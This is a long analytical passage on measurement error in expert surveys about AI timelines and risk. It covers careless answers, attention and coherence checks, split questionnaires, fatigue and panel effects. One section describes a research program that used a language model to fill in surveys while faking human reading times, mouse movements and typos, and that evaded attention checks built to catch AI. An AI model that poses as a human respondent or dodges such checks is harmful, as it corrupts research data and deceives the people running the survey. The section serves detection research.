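Careless answers distort survey results most when the true number is close to zero. A person who believes a risk is 0.1% can't understate it by more than 0.1 percentage points, but she can easily overstate it by 50. Mistakes about a rare event therefore tend to be overestimates, and because true cases are few, these mistakes make up a larger share of the reported cases.

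Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner (2015), in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, explain this with an example about citizenship. Suppose a survey of 20,000 people in the United States includes 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens, and one person in a thousand ticks the wrong box. About 19 citizens will be recorded as non-citizens, making up 3.7% of that group. If 70% of citizens vote, the survey will appear to show 13 non-citizens voting, even if none did. Almost any survey researcher would be very happy with an error rate of 0.1%, and nobody would notice it in a sample of 1,000 or 2,000 people.

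They were responding to Richman, Chattha and Earnest, who had used a survey of this kind to estimate how many non-citizens vote. When the survey asked the same people about citizenship in 2010 and 2012, 20 switched from citizen to non-citizen. None of the 85 who said they were non-citizens both times had a valid record of voting in 2010. In their reply, *Learning from small subsamples without cherry picking* (2016), Richman, Earnest and Chattha dispute that response error explains their result. They say that significant evidence of non-citizen voting remains after checking for response error in several ways. But both sides recommend or use repeated questions to find out who ticked the wrong box, and ESPAI doesn't repeat its questions in this way.

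StatsChat's *Difficulties in interpreting rare responses in surveys* (2013) discusses a clearer example, an American health study in which 45 of the 5,340 women who reported a pregnancy also reported being virgins at the time. That is 0.8%, so an error rate of under 1% would account for all of them.

A few careless answers can also distort the mean estimate of a small probability. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. If two of the 88 superforecasters had carelessly typed 50%, they would have raised the group's mean by more than a percentage point, about three times the median, but hardly moved the median itself. For an event that people think is 40% likely, the same two answers would have changed the mean by about a quarter of a point.

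Careless answers could also distort the early end of a timeline. ESPAI's published chance of HLMI by 2027 was 10%. If 10% of respondents were careless, the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 11%. It would be 0% only if every careless respondent had said that HLMI was practically certain within four years. That is unlikely, but the published data don't rule it out, although they do rule out a true chance of zero by 2047.

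### When everyone is slightly careless

All of these limits assume that most people answered well and only a minority typed nonsense. With weak satisficing, nearly everyone might stop thinking a little too early. There would then be no careful majority, and the limits would not apply.

If every researcher who believes the risk is 3% writes 5% because it is a rounder number, none of those answers is strictly careless, since each partly reflects what the person believes. The careless share is zero and the formula returns a median of exactly 5%, although the true median may be 3%. Counting every rounded answer as an error would bring ε close to 100%, and the formula would then allow any value between the lowest and highest answers. If people who write 5% believe anything from 2.5% to 7.5%, rounding alone leaves the median uncertain by a factor of three.

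Anchoring is worse, because it can move everyone's answers in the same direction, as LEAP's mistaken baseline may have done. We can't limit the possible size of that shift with any assumption about a careless minority.

Adding respondents would hardly narrow these ranges either, because in a large survey their width depends on the share of answers that are wrong. Manski and Molinari (2008), in *Skip sequencing*, propose judging a questionnaire by the width of the range it leaves, weighed against the cost of running it. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assume that asking one more question does not affect answers to the others, so their analysis leaves out fatigue.

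### Changes between surveys

Trends survive carelessness better than levels do. If the careless share is the same in two surveys and careless people write the same sort of thing both times, their contribution cancels out when one survey's average is subtracted from the other's:

observed change in mean = (1 − ε) × true change in mean

The mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. If a constant 10% of answers were careless, the true fall would be 5.6 points instead of 5. Constant carelessness therefore makes changes look slightly smaller than they are, but it can't create or reverse one. *Big data, big problems* (2021) similarly argues that a very large survey of COVID-19 symptoms could detect trends despite systematic biases, as long as these stayed the same or changed slowly.

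A careless person answering a question about timelines is likely to repeat a number of years rather than a date. Someone who types 5, 10 and 20 in every survey gives dates that move one year later each year. Between 2022 and 2023 this would have pushed the dates later, so it can't explain the 13-year move towards earlier dates.

The share of careless respondents may have changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, since impossible answers rose from 1.8% to 3.1% of the total. But a change of that size is far too small to explain the fall in the mean from 14% to 9%. If beliefs had stayed the same and nobody had been careless in 2022, 36% of the 2023 respondents would have had to write 0% without thinking to produce that fall. If careless respondents always wrote 50% instead, their share would have had to fall by at least ten percentage points, even though impossible answers became more common.

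Grace and colleagues also tested the change in HLMI dates by comparing trimmed means, which leave out the highest and lowest answers, among people who gave years. The time until a 50% chance of HLMI was about 12 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 17 years. A few extreme answers could not have produced that result.

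## Attention checks and coherence checks

Organisers can build checks into a survey to help estimate the share of careless responses. Attention checks test whether people read the questions, and coherence checks test whether a person's answers can all be true together. Most research on attention checks has studied the general public and paid online panels, and these checks are poorly suited to expert forecasts. Coherence checks suit them better, though they also miss many careless responses.

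### What attention checks catch

The simplest attention check is the instructed item, such as a grid row with the instruction to tick "completely disagree". Someone ticking a five-point scale at random will pass one time in five. A bogus item is a statement with one obviously right response, such as "I was born on 30 February". Rettig and Blom (2024), in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, point out that attentive people sometimes fail both kinds because they overthink the item or take an impossible statement as exaggeration.

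An instructional manipulation check, which Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko described in 2009, hides an unusual instruction in the text before a question, such as to ignore the question and write "I read the instructions" in the answer box. Hardly anyone would do that by chance, so passing is good evidence that a respondent read the text. Failing is weaker evidence of carelessness, since many people skip instructions they don't think they need.

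Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2015), in *Methods to Identify Inattentive Respondents*, call attention checks "screeners" and recommend them for finding respondents who shirk. One screener is not enough to classify a person reliably. A follow-up paper, *Using screeners to measure respondent attention on self-administered surveys*, reports that two grid items and two multiple-choice items work well. Four screeners would be a lot to add to a sixteen-minute survey like ESPAI.

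Some checks need no extra questions. Organisers can count long runs of identical answers, or flag anyone who finishes faster than a person could read the survey.

All of these tools detect people who skip or barely read the question. A researcher who reads the definition of HLMI closely and then writes down the first date that comes to mind will pass them all. This kind of weak satisficing is probably more common among experts than careless reading, so a perfect score on attention checks would be weak evidence that their forecasts are good.

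### Long texts and fast readers

Rettig and Blom tested an instructional manipulation check on 4,026 members of the German Internet Panel, a random sample of the country's population. Halfway through a 20- to 25-minute survey was a question about Germany leaving the European Union, and the text above it asked people to click on the survey's logo instead of answering. They randomly varied the length of this text from 58 to 347 words, and compared the results with a common rule that flags anyone who spends less than 300 milliseconds per word.

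| Text above the question | Clicked the logo | Time cut-off | Flagged as too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 79.4% | 17 seconds | 14.6% |
| One paragraph | 64.9% | 35 seconds | 40.3% |
| Two paragraphs | 57.5% | 54 seconds | 48.0% |
| Four paragraphs | 41.1% | 104 seconds | 67.8% |

So most people did not finish reading a 347-word text. AI surveys often use longer texts. The descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress that LEAP's experts had to compare total roughly 800 words. At 300 milliseconds per word, they would take about four minutes to read, which is about half the time LEAP experts spend on an average question.

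The time cut-off and the logo test gave the same result for 83% of people. But 10.2% of the sample clicked the logo and were still flagged as too fast, so nearly a quarter of the people flagged by the cut-off had read the instruction. Another 6.9% missed the instruction but spent long enough on the page to pass the cut-off. People with a university degree made up 33% of the sample but 44% of those wrongly flagged, probably because they read faster. A fixed cut-off would therefore be especially unreliable for AI researchers, since nearly all of them have degrees and many read technical text for a living.

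Longer panel membership was also associated with less attention. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the odds of passing were about 1.6 times as high for new recruits as for people who had belonged for four to six years. This is a mild warning for repeated surveys like LEAP, although veteran members may have learned that they can usually skip the introductory text.

### Dropping the people who fail

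Researchers often drop everyone who fails a check, which removes noise but also changes the makeup of the sample. In the German survey, women, older people and better-educated people passed more often. Dropping the 39% who failed would have raised the share of women from 48% to 52% and the share with degrees from 33% to 36%. These shifts are fairly small for such a large cut, and they would distort an average only if the groups gave very different answers. Losing 39% of respondents is a bigger problem in an expert survey, where a subgroup may start with only a few dozen people.

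Excluding respondents who fail a check also assumes that attention is a stable trait. Rettig and Blom note that researchers disagree about whether someone who fails one check is likely to fail a later one. If attention varies during the survey, failing a check on page five is a poor reason to discard the answers on page two.

Exclusion can do more damage in an experiment. Suppose an organiser wants to know whether a long briefing changes people's estimates of a risk, and gives half of the respondents a short text and half a long one. In both groups, 80% are patient people who put the risk at 10% on average, and 20% are hurried people who put it at 2%. The briefing changes nobody's mind. With the short text everyone passes a reading check, and the average is

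0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

When the briefing is long, hurried respondents fail the check and the organiser drops them, leaving an average of 10%. The briefing only changed who stayed in the data, but it seems to have raised estimates by 1.6 percentage points.

*A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had dropped people for failing a check given after the experimental treatment. It shows that this can bias the results even when both groups fail at the same rate, because different kinds of people may fail in each. A check given before the treatment avoids this problem, since the treatment can't have affected who passes it.

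Aronow and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino, who had given Americans different accounts of a proposed strike on an Al Qaeda nuclear lab. A nuclear strike was always 90% effective, while a conventional one was 90%, 70% or 45% effective. The original researchers then asked whether nuclear weapons were equally, moderately or much more effective, and dropped people who answered wrongly. Aronow and colleagues kept all 2,733 of their participants, recruited on the online platform Mechanical Turk. With everyone included, views on a nuclear strike were almost the same whether the conventional strike was 70% or 45% effective. Some of the people who "failed" the question had understood the story but considered a drop from 90% to 70% large. In this case excluding people weakened the original finding, but it could as easily have created one.

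ESPAI's comparison of question formats has a mild version of this problem. Grace and colleagues assigned the formats at random but then removed answers in which the probabilities fell over time, a mistake that is much easier to make in the fixed-years format. Even if all the removed answers came from the fixed-years half, they would make up about 6% of that half's answers, which is too few to explain much of the 17-year gap between the formats.

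A simple alternative is to keep everyone and publish the main results with and without the people who failed the checks. If the two sets of results are close, readers need not worry about that kind of carelessness. If they differ, readers can see how much the results depend on the exclusion.

### Trick items and eminent respondents

Senior scientists taking an hour-long survey may dislike questions that test whether they can follow instructions. No published study seems to have measured how senior experts react to these checks, and the evidence from other respondents is mixed. Rettig and Blom report that Oppenheimer and colleagues received no complaints. Silber, Roßmann and Gummer found mostly favourable attitudes towards the checks, but a small group of respondents deliberately ignored the instruction. More people complied when the researchers explained the purpose of the check.

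In the German survey, only 58 of the 4,294 people who started left before the end, 38 of them before answering the attention check, so the check can't have driven many people away. But these were volunteers in a long-running panel, and Rettig and Blom had worded the instruction carefully to avoid making people feel watched. The people who failed never knew they had been tested, so they had no reason to be annoyed.

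Experts seem more likely than other respondents to fail an attention check on purpose. Economists and computer scientists often run surveys themselves and will recognise the check. An expert who thinks it beneath her will fail it while answering every other question carefully, and deleting her answers would make the survey data worse.

A question about the definitions would be easier to defend. After defining "feasible", ESPAI could ask whether a robot that works in the lab but is not on sale would count. A wrong answer would reveal a misunderstanding that affects the forecast, and the survey could then show the definition again. The usual objection to comprehension checks is that they penalise less-educated people who were paying attention, but this is less of a worry when every respondent has a degree. Each check would still take time that the respondent could have spent on a forecast.

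### Testing whether the answers fit together

Coherence checks examine the forecasts themselves. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 20% chance of arriving within 10 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 40% chance within 50. Subtracting each number from the next gives the chance that it arrives in each period:

- in the first 10 years: 20%
- between 10 and 20 years: 50% − 20% = 30%
- between 20 and 50 years: 40% − 50% = −10%

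A negative probability is impossible, so at least one of her numbers must be wrong, but the check can't show which. If she meant 90% rather than 40% for the last one, she expects an even chance of HLMI at 20 years. If the 50% was the mistake and she meant 30%, she doesn't expect an even chance within 50 years. An organiser who guesses at the correction could move her date by decades. Deleting the answer avoids the guess but loses a respondent who may have made one typing error. Asking her is better, ideally while she is still on the page.

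Checking that a respondent's three numbers rise is a good way to catch people who type without looking. Three different numbers chosen at random will be in rising order only one time in six, so someone who answered four milestones this way would pass all four checks about once in 1,300 attempts. But few people are that careless, and anyone who has noticed that the numbers should rise can enter 10%, 50% and 90% every time without thinking about the milestone. So although a low failure rate is strong evidence against random typing, it is only weak evidence that respondents thought carefully.

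More demanding checks compare a person's answers to different questions. For example, her probability of extinction from AI can't exceed her probability of extinction from any cause. The organiser has to ask the same person both questions, which makes the survey longer. ESPAI did not ask the same person about both HLMI and full automation of labour.

### Coherence checks in a survey of economists

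*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, used coherence checks on a much longer questionnaire. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants forecast economic growth, employment and other outcomes for 2030 and 2050, first overall and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. The survey took eight hours on average, which gave participants many chances to answer inconsistently.

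The most important of the seven checks compares a respondent's overall forecast with their three conditional forecasts. An economist might expect annual growth of 2% if AI progress is slow, 2.5% if it is moderate and 4% if it is rapid. Since one of these scenarios has to happen, her overall forecast must lie between 2% and 4%. An overall forecast of 5% would contradict her conditional ones.

Another check also uses her probabilities for the scenarios. If she gives them 40%, 45% and 15%, her answers imply overall growth of about

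0.40 × 2% + 0.45 × 2.5% + 0.15 × 4% = 2.5%

But this check flagged only discrepancies of more than five times the stated forecast. A respondent who forecast 2.5% growth would have passed unless her scenarios implied growth above 15% or below −10%.

The remaining checks looked for:

- forecasts that did not rise or fall steadily from slow to rapid progress
- effects of AI that ran in the opposite direction from those given by more than 85% of participants
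- effects that changed direction between 2030 and 2050
- values outside a plausible range, such as growth below −2% or above 30%
- unemployment and the shares of three types of job adding up to more than 100%

Karger and colleagues emailed the experts and superforecasters whose answers were flagged, explained the problem and invited them to revise. The researchers told respondents that they did not have to change forecasts that reflected their real views, and offered another $50 to those who spent substantial time revisiting their answers. They did not contact respondents from the public. Afterwards, they removed a respondent's answers about an outcome only if the overall forecast still lay outside the conditional range.

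For economic growth, the checks had these effects:

| Group | People before | People after | Growth by 2050 if progress is rapid, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 64 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 52 | 47 | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 401 | 261 | 5.0% | 4.5% |

The growth results exclude 13 of the 159 experts and superforecasters (8%) and 35% of the public. The results for the share of adults in the labour force exclude 11% and 44%, respectively. The gap is partly because only the experts and superforecasters could revise their answers. Karger and colleagues don't report how many people were flagged at first or how many changed an answer, so the experts' original error rate is unknown.

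Random typing can't account for most of the public's errors. If a person typed four different numbers at random for the overall forecast and the three scenarios, the overall forecast would be the highest or lowest half the time, so they would fail for at least one of the two years about 75% of the time. Nearly half the public would have had to type at random to produce a failure rate of 35%. It seems more likely that many of them didn't understand how an overall forecast relates to the three scenarios, which is hard to pick up from a survey page.

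Excluding respondents who gave incoherent answers hardly changed the published medians. Economists' overall growth forecasts stayed at 2.5% for both years, and their 2030 forecast for the rapid-progress scenario fell from 3.5% to 3.3%. Among the public, the exclusions removed more than a third of respondents but lowered the median for rapid progress by only half a percentage point. Incoherent answers therefore did not explain the results, although the checks could not have detected a shared anchor or a misleading description of the scenarios.

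Two of the checks deserve some caution because they don't test coherence. An economist who disagrees with 85% of her colleagues, or who expects growth above 30%, may be consistent, and an email asking her to look again could feel like pressure to conform. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the checks may flag many reasonable forecasts, and say that one aim was to catch typing errors. After the checks, the growth forecasts became slightly more conservative, but the labour force forecasts tended to become slightly more extreme, so there is no consistent sign that the checks pushed experts towards the middle.

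### Low effort in LEAP

LEAP's organisers built a basic coherence check into the survey page to reject forecasts that are out of order. To screen for low effort, Murphy and colleagues also excluded anyone who both averaged under 15 minutes per survey and wrote fewer than ten words per explanation. Requiring both conditions avoids the main weakness of a time cut-off, which is that it can exclude panellists who finish quickly because inside information obliges them to skip questions.

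Across the first three surveys, the rule removed two experts (0.5%) and 35 members of the public (2.5%). This is some of the best direct evidence on experts, and it suggests blatant carelessness is rare among them. However, the rule is lenient. Experts' explanations averaged 92 words, but an expert who fell to twelve words and ten minutes would not have been removed.

Murphy and colleagues also asked whether low effort or poor understanding could explain why the public expected slower AI progress than the experts did. The organisers had forecasting accuracy scores for some members of the public from the institute's earlier studies. If carelessness explained the forecasts of slower progress, people with poor scores should expect systematically less progress than people with good ones.

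Correlations between respondents' accuracy and their forecasts ranged from −0.2 to 0.27, depending on the question. Even the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation in respondents' rankings. On self-driving taxis, drug discovery and electricity use, less accurate respondents expected faster progress, so giving more weight to accurate ones would widen the gap with experts. On AI investment and AI companions, the reverse was true.

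The test is clever, but it measures effort in this study only indirectly, through accuracy in an earlier one. The organisers had also recruited the public sample from highly engaged participants in past projects, which leaves fewer careless people to compare. They have not published the same comparison for experts, which would be worth doing once enough of LEAP's short-term questions have known answers.

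### Answers written by AI

Attention checks are meant to catch careless mistakes, which AI systems rarely make. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that reads a survey page, gets an answer from a language model and enters it with realistic reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. When the instructions were for humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. The program also had an invented age, income and education and kept a record of its earlier answers, so most coherence checks would not have stopped it either.

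In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues argue that completing a survey from a link is much easier than staying on a commercial panel, where companies track each member's identity and behaviour over time. They also distinguish fully automated respondents from people who use AI to help with their answers. Both points seem right, although one author works for the survey company Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

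Later measurements suggest that the problem varies widely between suppliers. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried twelve detection tests and kept the five that worked best. Of 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one of these five, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth.

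These figures come from platforms where strangers sign up for small payments. Expert surveys are safer in one important way, because the organisers choose whom to invite. ESPAI sends each invitation to a named author of a published paper, so nobody can enter it many times. But low pay discourages fraud on those platforms, and expert surveys pay much more. Zhang and colleagues had only one program that went undetected, and its designer knew all the tests in advance. It cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1. ESPAI paid $50, and LEAP pays its experts about $167 per survey.

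With invited experts, the realistic worry is that a busy person will hand part of the work to an AI system. Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may miss people who use AI only to help with their own answers. This kind of help may be common in online panels. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. No comparable figure exists for AI experts, who presumably use these tools more than most people.

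Whether such help does harm depends on what the expert delegates. Looking up a baseline with AI probably improves a forecast. Asking AI to write up reasons she has already worked out doesn't change her forecast, but it makes the length of her explanation useless as a sign of effort. LEAP's ten-word rule would stop working, and organisers could no longer detect fatigue from explanations getting shorter over the months. LEAP also gives prizes for the best explanations, which adds to the temptation to have AI write them.

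The worst case is an expert who lets an AI system choose the forecast. If many experts consult the same few models, their forecasts will cluster, and the panel will appear to agree more than its members do. These answers would be prompt, well explained and coherent, so attention and coherence checks would be unlikely to catch them. Organisers might do better to call a random sample of experts a week later and ask each to explain one of their forecasts.

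## Modular designs that ask each expert less

Attention and coherence checks catch some bad answers after people have given them, but asking each person fewer questions might prevent some. In a modular design, also called a split questionnaire, organisers divide the survey into parts and give each respondent a random selection. ESPAI already works roughly like this, so it shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of the design.

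### A core for everyone and modules for some

Cooney, Creel and colleagues (2020), in *Split Questionnaire Design Literature Review*, trace the idea to matrix sampling, in which each person gets a random sample of the questions. Raghunathan and Grizzle (1995) turned it into a design for surveys by adding rules about which parts go together and a method for filling in the missing answers. A simple version for AI forecasts has three forms:

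| Form | Core | Robots | Science | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The core contains the questions that need the most precise answers or that help predict the rest. A third of respondents never see the questions about jobs, so their answers are missing by design. This does much less harm than ordinary skipping because researchers assign the modules at random, so respondents who don't get the jobs module should hold much the same views as those who do. Each pair of modules also appears together on one form, so researchers can study how beliefs about robots and jobs are related.

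To calculate an average, researchers can simply use the people who got the question. For analyses that need a complete set of answers from everyone, Raghunathan and Grizzle proposed multiple imputation. A statistical model predicts each missing answer from the person's other answers and adds some random variation, since no prediction is exact. The researchers repeat this to make several complete copies of the data, calculate the result in each, and average the results. With M copies,

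total variance = average variance within a copy + (1 + 1/M) × variance between copies

If the copies disagree a lot, the other answers were poor predictors, and the second term widens the margin of error accordingly.

### An experiment on measurement error

*Reduction of Measurement Error due to Survey Length* (Peytchev and Peytcheva, 2017) is the best test of whether this improves answers. It used a 2004 web survey that took about 18 minutes, with respondents from an online panel and from pop-up messages on AOL's website. Six questions asked whether people ate and exercised more or less than they should, on a seven-point scale. The survey placed these questions early for 363 randomly chosen people, who reached them after 2.7 minutes on average, and later for another 369, who reached them after 10.2 minutes on average.

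Peytchev and Peytcheva treated the early answers as the benchmark. To imitate a split questionnaire, they deleted the early answers of a random third of respondents and imputed those answers 25 times.

| Measure | Early | Late | Simulated split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer on eating vegetables | 4.63 | 3.92 | 4.64 |
| Average bias over the six questions | Benchmark | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Average mean squared error | Not reported | 0.22 | 0.01 |
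| Correlation between eating vegetables and eating sweets | −0.29 | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| Share of variation in body mass index explained | 25% | 17% | 18% |

Mean squared error is squared bias plus variance, so it counts both systematic shift and random noise. The split questionnaire had a far lower mean squared error than the long one. It explained only slightly more of the variation in body mass index, though a different imputation model raised that share from 18% to 22%.

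These are large effects for seven and a half extra minutes, which makes them relevant to a sixteen-minute survey like ESPAI. But they are roughly the most that a split questionnaire could achieve, because the simulation kept only answers from people who had reached the questions after about three minutes. If organisers removed a third of an 18-minute survey, it would still last 12 minutes, and some module would have to come last.

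It is also unclear how much of the shift in averages came from tiredness. Random answers would pull every average towards the midpoint of 4, but the average for indoor exercise fell from 3.33 to 3.04 and the average for fruit from 4.20 to 3.46. Late respondents may have leaned towards the low end of the scale, or the intervening questions may have made them feel worse about their habits. The weaker link with body mass index is better evidence of lost attention, because a uniform shift in the answers would have left it unchanged.

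Cooney and colleagues also describe a survey in Pakistan that compared a split questionnaire with the full one and found no significant differences between the two sets of estimates. This suggests that splitting does little damage, but it also provides no evidence that fatigue changed people's answers to the full version.

### What ESPAI saves by random assignment

Grace explains that the organisers sent most questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents. At each stage of the survey, each person got one randomly chosen question, or one version of a question. Nearly everyone answered a small core: the question about the long-run impact of HLMI and one of the three versions of the extinction question.

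Dividing the questions among respondents reduces each person's work most for the 39 tasks. Grace and colleagues gave each person only four tasks, so a respondent filled in 12 pairs of a year and a probability instead of 117, and each task received around 250 estimates. At two and a half minutes per task, all 39 would take more than an hour and a half, which few researchers would do for $50.

Randomly assigning four tasks to each expert let the organisers cover all 39 tasks, though with a noisier forecast for each. Giving everyone the same four would have kept the survey just as short and produced more than 2,500 forecasts for each of those tasks, but none for the other 35.

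In a full split questionnaire, the organisers impute the missing answers. ESPAI's organisers instead calculate each forecast only from the answers of people who were asked the question, which is enough to forecast a single milestone.

### Bias against noise

Whether 250 answers from fresh respondents are better than 2,778 from tired ones depends on how widely the answers vary. A standard deviation of 20 years is a reasonable assumption for HLMI, given Adamczewski's figures. Among people who gave years, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance of HLMI ran from 7 to 50 years, which would imply a standard deviation of about 21 years if the answers followed a bell curve. Some of the real answers are enormous, so the calculation only suits an average that leaves out the extremes.

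The standard error, which measures the noise in an average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers:

- with 250 answers: 20 / √250 = 1.26 years
- with 2,778 answers: 20 / √2,778 = 0.38 years

Now suppose that answering all 39 tasks would shift the average by some number of years because people tired. The modular survey has the lower mean squared error if

bias² > 1.26² − 0.38² = 1.46

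which means a bias of more than about 1.2 years. The threshold rises and falls with the spread of opinion:

| Standard deviation | Standard error with 250 | Standard error with 2,778 | Bias above which modules win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 20 years | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 40 years | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The first row may suit most of the tasks better, because researchers expected all but six to be feasible within about ten years.

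A bias of 1.2 years would arise if an extra tenth of respondents stopped thinking and gave dates that were 12 years too early on average. This seems quite likely over an hour and a half of similar questions, although nobody has tested it on AI researchers. Many people would also quit such a long survey. If half did, the full version would lose some of its advantage in precision, and the threshold would fall to about 1.1 years.

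Modules are harder to justify for a small panel. If 60 experts each answer a quarter of the questions, every question gets 15 answers and a standard error of 5.2 years, compared with 2.6 if all 60 answer. Modules would then be worthwhile only if fatigue caused a bias of at least about 4.5 years. Organisers with a few dozen experts should probably cut questions instead.

Both kinds of error are small compared with the 17-year gap between ESPAI's two question formats for HLMI. Asking each expert fewer questions doesn't close that gap, but randomly assigning the formats let the organisers measure it without giving anyone extra questions.

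### What a modular survey loses

Giving each respondent only some of the questions leaves few answers from small subgroups. Around one in ten of the researchers were women, so a typical task has forecasts from about 25 women. With a standard deviation of 20 years, their average would have a margin of error of about eight years either way. Grace and colleagues found that citation count had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts, but they compared groups of only 53 to 63 people, so they could easily have missed a real difference of five years between two groups. Modules only partly explain why these groups were so small. The organisers seem to have looked up citations for a random 369 respondents, and random assignment then reduced these to the 229 who had usable HLMI forecasts.

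**How beliefs go together.** Giving each person only four of the 39 tasks makes it hard to tell whether, for example, researchers who expect AI to replicate machine learning papers soon also expect it to find security flaws soon. Each person answers only six of the 741 possible pairs of tasks. If the survey drew each person's tasks at random from the whole list, only about 22 people (2,752 × 6/741) got any particular pair, and half of those used each question format. With 22 people, a correlation of 0.4 is hard to tell from zero. Imputation would not help much, because it would depend on the same 22 people's answers.

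No respondent got both the HLMI and the FAOL question, so the answers can't show whether people who give early dates for one also give early dates for the other. Any statistical estimate of that relationship would depend mostly on the assumptions behind it.

Because no respondent gets both the HLMI and FAOL questions, the survey can't show whether individual researchers would give the two different dates. Giving both questions to a random tenth of respondents would produce about 270 pairs of answers and leave the survey unchanged for everyone else. Half of that group should get FAOL first, since people may adjust their second answer to fit their first.

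Anyone can already check the public data for contradictory forecasts, because most respondents gave forecasts for HLMI as well as for their four tasks. HLMI includes folding laundry, for example, so a researcher's date for HLMI should not come before her date for laundry.

Some readers have mistaken unassigned questions for skipped ones. AI Impacts reports that the three versions of the extinction question each received between 655 and 1,321 answers, with the fewest (from 24% of respondents) for the version about the next 100 years. Grace suspects that this is why some readers thought only a handful of people had answered questions about extinction. But Grace and colleagues' counts for the three versions add up to 2,637, or 95% of respondents. Reporting how many people saw each question alongside how many answered it would prevent most of this confusion.

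### Shuffling modules to measure fatigue

Random assignment alone does not show whether people tire. For example, ESPAI always asks its extinction question at the end, so the groups that got its three versions should have been equally tired.

To measure fatigue, the organisers have to randomise when people see a question as well as who sees it, as in the experiments on the general public. Shuffling the order of the modules would do this without giving anyone extra questions. In the survey that Peytchev and Peytcheva used, the researchers had randomised the position of the diet and exercise questions only to protect other experiments, but this also made it possible to measure fatigue.

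ESPAI could do this with its four tasks. With about 250 estimates for each of 39 tasks, it would have nearly 10,000 forecasts, or roughly 2,400 in each of the four positions. An analyst would compare first-position and fourth-position forecasts of the same task, then average the differences over all the tasks. With a standard deviation of 20 years, the margin of error would be a little over one year, which is about the size of the bias that matters in the calculation above. The analyst could also use this comparison to detect a rise of about one percentage point or more in impossible answers, which were 3.1% of the total in 2023. If ESPAI's software shuffles the tasks and records their order, the organisers may already have the data.

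As the milestones come true, researchers could also compare the accuracy of early and late forecasts. That would be a better test than a shift in the average, which doesn't show which answers were worse.

Shuffling spreads out the influence of earlier questions but, as Cooney and colleagues point out, does not remove it. They recommend keeping questions on the same topic together in a logical order, because people recall information more easily when they stay on one subject. This favours shuffling whole modules rather than individual questions.

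Shuffling the order of a sixteen-minute survey only measures the fatigue that builds up in sixteen minutes. To find out how much fatigue all 39 tasks would cause, the organisers would have to give a small random group of experts many more than four tasks each.

### Spreading the questions over time

Organisers can also ask less at each sitting and come back later, but this doesn't always work. The *Modular Survey Design* experiment ended one part of a survey with a request to complete another. More people failed to respond than with a single request, and measurement error did not fall. Paying a larger share of the money for the first part seemed to raise participation.

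A panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, has a further problem called panel conditioning, in which taking earlier surveys changes people's answers or how they answer. They may learn how surveys work, for example that a certain answer brings follow-up questions. They may also learn the content of particular questions. Either could encourage shortcuts, but familiarity could also make hard questions easier and so reduce satisficing.

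*Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time* (Kraemer, Silber and colleagues, 2023) tested this with six surveys of members of a German commercial online panel. Each survey randomly assigned people to one of two versions of the same questions and measured satisficing by the difference in their answers. In the first survey, for example, 78% said that the state, rather than individuals, should be responsible for providing housing when that option came first, but only 50% did when it came last. If everyone had weighed both options carefully, the order should have made no difference.

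The gap was 28 percentage points in the first survey and between 14 and 21 points in the next five. Across six such experiments, which also measured agreeing with statements and saying "don't know", Kraemer and colleagues found no consistent rise or fall. A control group took all six surveys but saw these questions only in the last one. In that survey, the control group satisficed about as much as people who had already seen the questions five times.

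This is fairly good evidence against a steep decline, but it does not rule out moderate changes. The margin of error on the comparison with the control group was more than half the size of the satisficing effect, so familiarity could have made satisficing 50% stronger without the experiment detecting it. The participants were also used to surveys before the study began, so any change in their habits may already have happened. Rettig and Blom found that veteran members of another German panel paid less attention than new recruits, but they compared different people at one time, while Kraemer and colleagues followed the same people.

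Repeated surveys could change AI experts' answers in a way that has little to do with effort. A researcher who knows that LEAP will send new questions next month may start reading about AI forecasts. This may improve her answers, but it also makes her less typical of the researchers she is supposed to represent.

The other risk is attrition, the gradual loss of panel members. Between 36% and 47% of the German participants left before the sixth survey, depending on the group. Kraemer and colleagues found no significant difference in satisficing between those who left and those who stayed. For a forecasting panel, it matters more whether the people who leave hold different beliefs from those who stay. Suppose 60% of a panel expect HLMI in an average of 25 years and the other 40% expect it in an average of 40, which makes the overall average 31. If everyone in the second group leaves, the average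 falls to 25 without anyone changing their mind. Organisers can avoid this false trend by comparing only the people who answered both times, although the remaining panel will still be unrepresentative.

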